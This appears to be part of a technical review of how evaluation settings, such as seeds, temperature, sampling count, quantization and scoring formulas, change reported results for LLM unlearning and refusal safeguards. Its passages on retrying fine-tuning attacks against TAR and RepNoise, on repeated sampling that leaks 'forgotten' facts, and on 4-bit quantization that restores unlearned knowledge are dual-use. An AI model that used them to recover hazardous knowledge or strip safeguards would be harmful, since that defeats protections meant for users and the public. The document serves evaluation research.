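where μ is the average that the setup would give over endless reruns and ε is the deviation in this particular run. Averaging n independent runs divides the standard deviation of ε by √n, so four runs halve it. Averaging can't remove a difference in μ, which arises when two researchers choose settings that measure different things. One might score a model's most probable answer, for example, and another the most revealing of 128 answers.

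### Seeds in training and unlearning

Qi and colleagues, who ran the chat-template test on TAR, also repeated the experiments behind TAR and RepNoise, a second safeguard meant to keep a model from answering harmful requests even after someone trains it further to undo the protection. They ran each published test five times with different random seeds, and the published figures fell within the range of their results.

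The worst runs, however, showed almost no protection. TAR's developers had reported accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions near chance in two of three tests and about 45% in the third. In the reruns, the highest accuracy in each test was above 60%, close to the level before unlearning. In several tests of RepNoise, the worst runs left the model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

The original RepNoise code had no randomness, so rerunning it would have reproduced the published figure without showing how much results vary across random seeds.

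Whether the average or the worst run matters depends on the claim. The average fairly summarizes what happens to users who weaken a safeguard by accident. But someone who wants to remove the safeguard can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

Unlearning results also depend on the seed used to train the target model. Researchers commonly train one model, run an unlearning method on it three to ten times with different unlearning seeds, and report the spread. In *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) compared this practice with using eleven training seeds and one unlearning run per seed. They tested five methods on small image classifiers.

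The largest discrepancies came from SSD, which was also in the WMDP comparison, and a variant called LFSSD. Both methods are deterministic: from the same trained model they always produce the same unlearned model. If Z is the score and S the training seed, the variance of the score splits into two parts,

var(Z) = var(E[Z | S]) + E[var(Z | S)].

The variation in unlearning results has two parts. The first is the variation between training seeds, and the second is the average variation between unlearning runs that start from the same model. The common practice of repeating unlearning from a single model can detect only the second part, which is zero for a deterministic method. Suppose such a method leaves forget-set accuracies of 0%, 5% and 40% on three target models trained with different seeds. A study that used only the first model would report perfect forgetting, and one that used only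 the third would report failure, both with no variation.

For methods with random steps, using a single training seed can also make the spread look too large, because unlearning runs that start from that model may happen to vary more than runs that start from most others. Adding more unlearning seeds doesn't fix either problem.

Lanyon and colleagues compared only one example of each design per dataset and did not test language models, though they found a similar problem in a document-ranking task. Still, the arithmetic applies to any deterministic method. Papers that start from the checkpoint TOFU's team released share one training seed. This removes one difference between the papers, but repeated unlearning from that checkpoint can't show whether the ranking of methods would hold for a checkpoint trained with a different seed.

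### Refusals that change between runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety benchmark's results vary with seemingly trivial changes in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and counted how many it fulfilled.

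Even five runs on the same checkpoint at a temperature of 0.7 differed enough to affect how a researcher might interpret the result, and the spread was generally wider for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. The largest gap between fine-tuning seeds was between one version of Llama that fulfilled 73% of the requests and another that fulfilled 82%.

Random sampling of the answers probably can't explain all of that gap. If every request had the same 78% chance of being fulfilled, the standard deviation between runs would be about 2 percentage points, and the highest and lowest of five runs would typically differ by 4.6 points. Real requests differ in how reliably a model refuses them, which makes the sampling noise even smaller. The seeds therefore probably produced models that behave differently, although a gap selected as the largest of many tends to be partly due to chance.

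Fraser and colleagues' main finding holds despite this noise, since fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially in every case. The effect of temperature is less certain. The Llama models were on average more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a study with one seed might have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on Mistral. Published safety benchmarks have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0. A later paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), reports that conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the choice of benchmark and evaluator.

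Total scores don't show which requests a model refused. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once.

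| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

Many of these changes involve partial compliance. With only two labels, the average share of changed prompts across the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counts as safe. The percentages also depend on the number of runs. One deviating answer in 20 is enough to count a prompt as changed, so more runs can raise the percentages but not lower them.

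Some of the changes come from the judge, which ran at its default temperature of 1. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 prompts, but the judge labeled the identical answers inconsistently for nine of them. If that rate of 5.8% held for all 876 prompts, the judge alone would produce about 51 changes, compared with the 81 that Larsen observed. This rough estimate suggests that much of the apparent instability at temperature 0 could be judge noise. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only one of the 643 prompts with five identical answers.

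Larsen warns that evaluators with different seeds could reach contradictory conclusions about the same model. This is clearly true for individual prompts, but a rate over many prompts varies much less. At temperature 1, an average of 7.4% of Llama's five answers to a prompt differed from that prompt's most common label. If prompts vary independently, the standard deviation of the overall refusal rate across the 876 prompts is at most √(0.074/876), or about 0.9 percentage points. On a benchmark of 100 similar prompts, it would be at most 2.7 points.

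Across all 20 settings, Gemma refused 78.5% of the prompts, Llama 79.3% and Qwen 3 92.5%. A single run could easily reverse the order of Gemma and Llama, but Qwen 3 would almost certainly still have the highest refusal rate.

The instability was also concentrated in certain topics. In a separate analysis of Llama, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A benchmark with many copyright requests would therefore look much less repeatable than one without them.

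### One answer or the worst of many

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. Larsen saw at least one full compliance in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For half of those combinations, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was two or fewer. Likewise, a fact the model was meant to forget has leaked if any one of a user's attempts brings it out.

Most unlearning evaluations use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so gives only one answer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, instead sample many answers and score the most revealing one. If S_1, …, S_k are the scores of k independent answers to a question, each between 0 and 1, then

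leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)],

averaged over the questions. With yes-or-no scores, this is the probability that at least one of k answers leaks. A 5% chance per answer becomes 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, over 20 answers.

However, an average leak rate of 5% does not always lead to 64% over 20 answers. If 5% of the questions leaked every time and the rest never did, the result would still be 5%. How much leak@k grows therefore depends on how the leaks are spread over the questions, which can't be seen from the average.

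To estimate leak@k, Reisizadeh and colleagues generated n = 200 answers to each question. If c of them leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With four answers, one of which leaks, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.5. This uses all the generated answers and is less noisy than drawing one batch of k.

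The table shows results, in percentages, for Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU's 10% forget set. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. Answers were sampled from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Greedy | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Retain model | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| GradDiff | 29.5 | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
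| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 9.5 | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| LoUK | – | 4.9 | 20.4 | 60.2 |
| RULE (Reisizadeh and colleagues' method) | – | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

Every score rises with k, and Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing unlearning methods fail to make models forget. But the retain model, which never saw the forgotten authors, still reaches 62.2% at k = 128. Many of the questions have only a few plausible answers, such as a genre or a language, so 128 guesses will often include the right one. The scorer's false positives also accumulate across that many answers.

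The formula from the reformatting experiments, (U − R) / (T − R), corrects for this by placing each unlearned model on a scale from the retain model to the target model. For NPO, the remaining share is 41% with greedy decoding, 31% at k = 1 and 47% at k = 128. For GradDiff, it is 82%, 77% and 81%. Greedy decoding already showed that both methods left a good deal of knowledge behind, and drawing 128 answers changes this result much less than the raw scores suggest. BLUR-NPO scores below the retain model at every k, so its 55.2% is not evidence of remaining knowledge.

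The number of sampled answers can still change how methods rank. LoUK leaks less than half as often as BLUR-NPO on a single answer but more often at k = 128. RULE repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set. RULE's score of 4.1% is far below the retain model's, so it suppresses correct guesses too. That may suit a developer who never wants the fact to appear, but it doesn't meet TOFU's goal of matching the retain model.

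Greedy decoding and single samples give similar average leak rates but can produce different results on individual questions. A model unlearned with NPO leaked on 19% of questions under greedy decoding. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled from the same model, its leak rate was 62.4% on those questions and 10.7% on the others, for an overall average of 20.5%.

On the news half of MUSE, the score is ROUGE recall against short answers. After NPO, it rose from 0.23 for one answer to 0.94 for the best of 128, and after BLUR-NPO, it rose from 0.12 to 0.79. A retain model can produce the right words here too. When asked for the new number of bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, the retain model correctly gave 669 in the most revealing of its 64 answers. It may have guessed a nearby number or learned the fact from other training data.

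For WMDP, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU and NPO. The RMU model's multiple-choice score rose with k, the number of sampled answers, but this is weak evidence because eight random guesses would include the correct letter 90% of the time. Its free-text answers are more informative. A judge found almost no leakage in them when sampling was close to greedy, but leakage clearly grew with k when sampling was unrestricted. The NPO model stayed at 26% in multiple choice and wrote gibberish when asked for free text. When the researchers added an option for not knowing the answer, the NPO model chose it more than 90% of the time.

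Sampling settings matter as much as the number of answers. A harness can restrict each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a limit called top-p. With top-p at 0.2, the most probable token is the only choice whenever its probability is at least 20%, so sampling is almost greedy whatever the temperature. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with k at that setting, even at a temperature of 1, but it did grow at a temperature of 0.2 with no top-p limit. A paper that reports only the temperature therefore omits the more important setting.

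The noise is tiny compared with these effects. Reisizadeh and colleagues repeated the TOFU evaluation of one unlearned model 25 times with new generation seeds. The average score was 0.261 when they scored one answer and 0.830 when they took the worst of 128, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.007. More repetitions would make both averages more precise but would not narrow the gap between them.

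### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

Dorna and colleagues used quantization to test metrics, but many users use it to save memory, and a harness can often apply it through a single loading option. Fraser and colleagues, for instance, ran their judge in 4-bit form. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantizing an unlearned model can drastically change the result.

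The experiments used gradient ascent and NPO to unlearn the two halves of MUSE, with and without a term to protect the retain set. The table shows how well the models could continue passages from the Harry Potter books word for word, measured by ROUGE.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retain model | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
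| Gradient ascent, also trained on the retain set | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, predictions on the retain set held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, also trained on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, predictions on the retain set held steady | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

On average, methods with a retain term left 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Gradient ascent without a retain term left none at either precision, but only because it had destroyed the model, which also scored zero on the retain set. Two 4-bit quantization methods that were more elaborate gave similar results on the news articles.

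The retain model serves as a control. Its score hardly changed, so rounding doesn't make the books easier to recite for a model that never read them. For gradient ascent with steady predictions, the remaining share of the knowledge is about zero at full precision and (75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6), or 86%, at 4 bits. The two methods that trained on the retain set score almost the same at full precision (0.0 and 0.4) but differ widely at 4 bits (17.9 and 66.0).

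Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by how small the changes made in unlearning are. In its simplest form, N-bit quantization replaces a weight w with

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so the change survives. Most small changes don't cross a rounding boundary at 4 bits, so the quantized model ends up close to a quantized copy of the target model.

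The utility scores fit this explanation. After gradient ascent with steady predictions, quantization raised the score for knowledge of the retain set from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the quantized target model's 50.5, so rounding had reversed the loss of retain-set knowledge as well as the forgetting.

Making larger changes to selected parts of the model prevented much of the recovery. This reduced the same method's 4-bit recall from 75.6 to 16.4, but it also reduced its 4-bit score on the retain set from 51.3 to 35.5.

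Quantization gives the same rounded weights every time, so rerunning the test at one precision would not reveal that the score changes at another. The full-precision and 4-bit scores are both correct, but they are for two different models that users might run. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can make the 4-bit version, so a claim about forgetting should cover it.

### Why temperature zero still varies

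Greedy decoding has no random choices, yet the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. This happens because computers store a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of addition can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A language model adds up millions of products, and a tiny difference can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

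*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the variation on shared servers to the number of requests they process together. A server combines requests from several users into a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The order of addition, and therefore the rounding, changes with the server's load, which users can't see or control.

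The company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, processing 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of these routines, compared with 26 seconds normally.

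These differences can also affect accuracy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format.

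AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. Two models that don't write out long reasoning varied less on both tests, because an early difference can grow more over a long answer. Letter scoring on WMDP should vary even less, because it needs only one set of probabilities per question and rounding matters only when two letters are almost tied. However, unlearning can produce many near-ties if it pushes all four letters towards equal probability.

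Exact repetition makes it easier to check someone else's work, but it doesn't make a score more accurate. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) notes that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong". Exact repetition can also hide uncertainty, as it did in the RepNoise code. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and error bars of several sampled runs, and suggest FP32 for teams that report a single greedy run.

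## Unlearning methods compared again in one codebase

Scores from two papers are hard to compare if the papers ran different code, even if each score repeats exactly. When Dorna and colleagues released OpenUnlearning in March 2025, most unlearning methods existed only in the code of whichever benchmark their developers had used. RMU had code only for WMDP, and UNDIAL, a newer method, had none for TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. TOFU had no version of MUSE's privacy tests, and the two benchmarks used different formulas for NPO.

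NPO shows how one name can come to cover several methods. Its forget term is the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β),

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model gives the forget answer during unlearning and before it. The push to lower p_new fades as p_new falls, and β controls how fast. Most versions add a retain term, and this is where they differ. OpenUnlearning adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, instead add a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. Their main text recommends a weight of 20 for this penalty, while an appendix sets it to 1, so a reader who wants to reproduce their NPO has to guess.

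In OpenUnlearning, a researcher writes a method once, as a Python class with a configuration file, and can then run it on all three benchmarks. Dorna and colleagues list nine methods in the first version of the paper and count 13 in the NeurIPS abstract. The TOFU and MUSE code pages now direct users to OpenUnlearning for maintained versions.

Some changes only save time. MUSE's code evaluated one example at a time, and TOFU's padded every text to 512 tokens. OpenUnlearning processes examples in batches and pads only to the longest text in each batch, which should change scores only through rounding. Other changes affect what the scores measure. TOFU's code tested models on the questions they had trained on, so Dorna and colleagues switched to paraphrased questions. They also generated more fictional authors that no model had seen, because the privacy tests need a comparison group.

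### Eight methods and three scores

With this code, Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B. GradDiff, NPO and RMU appeared earlier in this report. SimNPO is NPO without the comparison to the original model. UNDIAL lowers the score of each token to be forgotten in the model's own predictions, then trains the model to imitate the result. AltPO trains the model to prefer made-up but plausible answers. IdkNLL and IdkDPO train it to answer "I don't know", the first through rejection tuning and the second through DPO.

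Each method received three scores between 0 and 1. The memorization score is higher when the model remembers less, and combines extraction strength, exact memorization, the truth ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer. The privacy score covers four attacks of the kind MUSE uses, and is highest when they work as well on the unlearned model as on the retain model. The utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a check for gibberish in answers to questions about the forgotten authors, relative to the target model.

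The paper ranks methods by the harmonic mean of the three scores, a procedure taken from a 2025 unlearning competition. An appendix repeats the ranking without the privacy score. The table shows both rankings, along with a plain average of the three scores, which the paper doesn't report.

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy | Plain average |
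|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

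SimNPO is first with privacy and sixth without it. GradDiff is last with privacy and first without it. The arithmetic for SimNPO is

with privacy: 3 / (1/0.32 + 1/0.63 + 1/1.00) = 3 / 5.71 = 0.53,
without: 2 / (1/0.32 + 1/1.00) = 2 / 4.13 = 0.48,

which matches the published 0.49 up to rounding. For GradDiff, whose privacy score is 0.00327 before rounding, it is

with privacy: 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.00327 + 1/0.79) = 3 / 308 = 0.010,
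without: 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 2 / 2.30 = 0.87.

The eight models are the same in both columns, but the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.63 if the three methods at 0.15 share a rank. Reversing one ranking would therefore predict the other better than using it unchanged.

This happens because the harmonic mean of three scores can't exceed three times the smallest, however good the other two are. GradDiff's privacy score of 0.003 therefore limits its final score to about 0.01, and the limit for AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO is about 0.18. Those three methods differ by up to 0.11 in memorization, but their final scores are all between 0.14 and 0.15. The privacy score is itself a harmonic mean of four attack scores, so a single attack score of about 0.0008 could produce GradDiff's 0.003 even if the other three were perfect.

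The ranking depends heavily on the formula used to combine the three scores. With a plain average of the three, SimNPO stays first, but GradDiff moves from last to second, and the correlation with the published ranking is only about 0.1.

### Which ranking fits TOFU's aim

Unlearning methods on TOFU are meant to reproduce the retain model, so its scores can be used to judge the rankings. It scores 0.31 on memorization, 1.00 on privacy and 0.99 on utility. When privacy is included, its aggregate is 0.58, higher than that of any method. The appendix also lists 0.58 for the ranking without privacy, but the harmonic mean of 0.31 and 0.99 is 0.47. With that correction, six of the eight methods rank above the retain model when privacy is excluded.

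That happens because the memorization score has no target, so more forgetting always counts as better. The retain model scores only 0.31 because it guesses some answers correctly, so GradDiff's 0.97 means that it does far worse than a model that never saw the data. If we rank the methods by how close their memorization scores are to 0.31, SimNPO comes first, at a distance of 0.01, and GradDiff comes last, at 0.66. This ranking doesn't use the privacy score, yet its correlation with the published one is 0.90. So the two columns differ mostly in whether they treat more forgetting as always better. On TOFU, more forgetting isn't always better, so the ranking with privacy is more sensible.

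SimNPO's lead over RMU is another matter. It is 0.01, and the table has no error bars.

### Tuning on one score and ranking on another

Dorna and colleagues report 27 tuning trials for each method, but the published grids contain 27 combinations for five of the methods, 24 for SimNPO, and 20 each for GradDiff and IdkNLL. These differences matter less than how they chose among the trials. They selected the setting with the best harmonic mean of memorization and utility. They left out privacy because measuring it requires a retain model, which a real developer wouldn't have. They consider it legitimate to tune on the forget set because the developer knows which data it wants to erase.

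The argument is reasonable, but it means that each method entered the final ranking with a setting chosen by a different score from the one used to rank it. Suppose GradDiff had a gentler setting with memorization 0.35, privacy 0.60 and utility 0.95 (invented numbers). Its selection score would be 0.51, so the procedure would choose the published setting, with 0.87, instead. In the final ranking, the gentler setting would have scored 0.54 and beaten SimNPO.

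SimNPO may have benefited from the reverse. The procedure looked for as much forgetting as possible without loss of utility, and the best result among SimNPO's 24 settings was 0.49. SimNPO's memorization score is close to the retain model's, but the procedure did not select for this. A wider grid might have included a more aggressive setting, which the procedure would have selected and which might then have ranked lower.

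Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that model selection can change the rankings considerably and that the field has no standard for it. They released all the unlearned checkpoints from the comparison, so others can apply a different selection rule without training any models.

### One learning rate for everyone

Many benchmarks don't tune the methods they compare. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at eight earlier unlearning benchmarks for models that take both images and text, and found that five used the same training settings for every method. Their own benchmark, GEMMU, published in October 2026, shows the problems this can cause.

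One comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B tested RMU against KL Min, which is gradient ascent plus a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set. Each method's score was its average on retained concepts minus its average on forgotten ones, using images and questions held out from training. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU scored clearly higher, and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL Min scored much higher than RMU. Two benchmark teams that chose different learning rates could therefore have published opposite conclusions, even if each team used its chosen rate for both methods.

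Chew and colleagues then tuned the settings of each of nine methods using only the training examples. The concepts were 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models had already learned. The table gives the score on held-out examples, computed from the published results, with the rank in parentheses. IDK trains the model to decline to answer, and MANU removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

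| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 60.9 (1) | 53.7 (2) |
| IDK | 34.4 (2) | 31.4 (3) |
| KL Min | 34.0 (3) | 0.6 (7) |
| SCRUB | 31.1 (4) | 59.0 (1) |
| RMU | 17.9 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | 4.2 (6) | 21.6 (5) |
| LLMU | 1.6 (7) | 1.2 (6) |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 (8) | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | −0.1 (9) | −1.2 (9) |

GradDiff and SCRUB, two of the oldest and simplest methods, rank highest in GEMMU, whereas an earlier benchmark had put the newer MANU ahead of GradDiff. The ranking did change, as Chew and colleagues say, but the change can't be attributed to tuning alone, because GEMMU also replaced invented identities with knowledge from pretraining and tested on new images. The paper doesn't rank all nine methods at one shared setting, so readers can't isolate the effect of tuning.

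The ranks also make some gaps look larger than they are. IDK and KL Min are 0.4 points apart on LLaVA, and IDK and RMU are less than 0.1 points apart on Qwen. The experiment used only one random seed. NPO's last place may come from the formula, because the paper's description of NPO mentions no retain term. On both models, NPO damaged retained knowledge about as much as the knowledge it was meant to remove.

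The search may also have been too narrow. For the eight methods that have a learning rate, the selected value was the highest one tried in 11 of 16 cases, so the best value may lie above the grid. The clearest example is KL Min. Its selected learning rate for LLaVA was 5 × 10⁻⁵, the top of that grid, but the grid for Qwen stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵. At that rate, KL Min barely changed Qwen's accuracy on the concepts it was meant to forget (88.81% against 88.82% before, for multiple-choice questions with images). Its fall from third place to seventh could be due to Qwen itself or to the lower maximum learning rate. IDK nearly had the same problem, since only the highest of its four learning rates produced any forgetting on Qwen's fruit questions.

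Even with tuning settled, the order of RMU and KL Min on LLaVA depends on averaging scores across picture and text questions. Half of GEMMU's questions come with a picture and half name the concept in text. RMU makes the model fail on picture questions but leaves its answers to text questions nearly intact. It scores 37.2 on picture questions, compared with 15.6 for KL Min, but −1.4 on text questions, compared with 52.4. A harness that tested only picture questions would reverse the published order of these two checkpoints.

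### Making the methods retain the same amount

Methods are still hard to compare after each is tuned separately, because one forgets more and another retains more. Wang and colleagues found this with gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU. They first make the retained ability equal, then compare only forgetting.

They do this by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning,

θ_mix = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after,

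with α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the unlearning is undone, and at α = 1 it is complete. They look for the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a set share of its original extraction strength on retained data, 95% for Phi-1.5 and 90% for Llama-2-7B. Wang and colleagues prefer this to further tuning because mixing changes the model smoothly and needs no new training, whereas small changes in training settings can have large and unpredictable effects. In their example, gradient ascent forgot more than NPO before the adjustment, but NPO forgot more after it.

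The table shows extraction strength after mixing on each of TOFU's three forget sets. Lower is better. "Refusal" means training on "I don't know" answers, and "KL" is the method Chew and colleagues call KL Min.

| Method | Llama-2, 1% | Llama-2, 5% | Llama-2, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
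| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.37 | **0.30** | **0.25** |
| GradDiff | **0.03** | 0.34 | **0.10** | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| KL | 0.05 | **0.10** | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Refusal | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 | **0.13** | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Four methods each rank first in at least one column. With the 5% forget set, gradient ascent ranks last on Llama-2 but first on Phi-1.5. When Wang and colleagues tested with paraphrased answers, it ranked last on Phi-1.5 too, with an extraction strength of 0.235, compared with 0.237 before unlearning. They suspect that it had overfitted to the original sentences.

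The equalizing is also less exact than described. On Llama-2 with the original wording, the mixed models keep between 85% and 95% of the original score on retained data, although the rule requires at least 90%. The printed search procedure may be the reason, because it halves the range of α at every step and then returns the last value it tried, even if that value failed the test. Returning the last value that passed would fix this.

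A more basic reservation is that the procedure tests the mixed model rather than the one the unlearning method produced, so the result applies only to developers who also plan to mix. It measures how much forgetting remains after someone partly undoes the unlearning to recover lost ability. This is useful to know, and it is fairer than comparing a ruined model with an intact one, but a method could do well on it and still be hard to use without mixing.

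Wang and colleagues found that tuned versions of gradient ascent with a retain term hold up well against newer methods, as did Chew and colleagues. Dorna and colleagues, however, ranked GradDiff, which is a method of this type, last. The studies used different models and data, which may explain the disagreement. The scoring may also contribute, because only the ranking by Dorna and colleagues penalizes a model for forgetting more than the retain model would.

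### Same codebase, different experiments

Papers that use the same codebase can still run different experiments. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, used OpenUnlearning for eleven methods. The released MUSE checkpoints had been trained on the raw text of news articles and books, not on questions about them. Before unlearning, they therefore fine-tuned the target model on question-answer pairs from both the forget set and the retain set, and the retain model on the retain pairs only. This makes question answering a fairer test of knowledge, because the model has been trained on the format. But their MUSE scores start from a different model than those of a paper that used the released checkpoint unchanged.

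On TOFU, Tiwary and colleagues' results for NPO look like the opposite of those from Dorna and colleagues, although both teams used Llama-3.2-1B. Dorna and colleagues found that NPO kept 99% of the target model's utility but scored 0.06 on privacy. Tiwary and colleagues report that with the 10% forget set, NPO's answers to retained questions contained only 19% of the content words that were in the reference answers but not in the questions, compared with 59% for SimNPO. However, NPO got a perfect 1.0 for resistance to leakage.

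Much of this contradiction probably comes from the metrics. TOFU's model utility covers retained authors, real authors and world facts, while the word count covers only retained authors. A model can also easily pass the privacy attacks in the earlier comparison and fail the leakage test, or the reverse, because the attacks use the model's probabilities and the leakage test uses only its written answers. The leakage test checks whether answers about forgotten authors look odder (more refusals, more repetition) than answers about authors who never existed.

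The training settings differed too. Tiwary and colleagues used one fixed setting for each method on each benchmark and reported no search. For the method both papers call UNDIAL, they set the weight of the retain term to 0 on TOFU, which switches the term off, whereas Dorna and colleagues had tried weights of 1, 2 and 5.

### Goal, method or harness

One could fairly object that little of this concerns the harness. A learning rate is part of the method, or at least of how someone applies it, and dropping privacy from a score is a decision about what unlearning is for.

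The objection is right about learning rates. The learning rate affects the model during training, before there is a checkpoint to test, so RMU at 10⁻⁵ and RMU at 5 × 10⁻⁵ are different models and should get different scores. But the harness computes the score that determines which of 20 or 27 checkpoints a paper presents as the method. Changing that score can therefore change the published weights as well as the published numbers.

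The objection about privacy is partly right. Someone who wants to remove hazardous knowledge may not care whether an outsider can detect the removal, and may welcome a model that does worse on the topic than one that never learned it. For that person, GradDiff's first place is legitimate. But someone who asked for their personal data to be removed has reason to care whether the removal can be detected. And on TOFU, a score that places six methods above the retain model doesn't measure the benchmark's own goal.

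The choice between a harmonic mean and a plain average is closer to a true harness effect, since the checkpoints, metrics and list of goals stay the same, but it still involves judgment. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because, in their view, good utility can't make up for bad privacy. Neither formula settles how much the difference between 0.003 and 0.06 should matter, and with a harmonic mean, differences like this determine most of the order in the lower half of the table.

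Few of the changes are purely implementation details that nobody would defend as a choice of goal or method. These include padding and batching, the value of α that a search returns, and the retain model's aggregate, which the appendix of the OpenUnlearning paper repeats from the other ranking. The two formulas for NPO also count if a paper doesn't say which one it used. Dorna and colleagues removed many such differences, but they didn't publish a test that ran the same checkpoints through both the old and new code, so it is unknown how much these differences affected earlier results.

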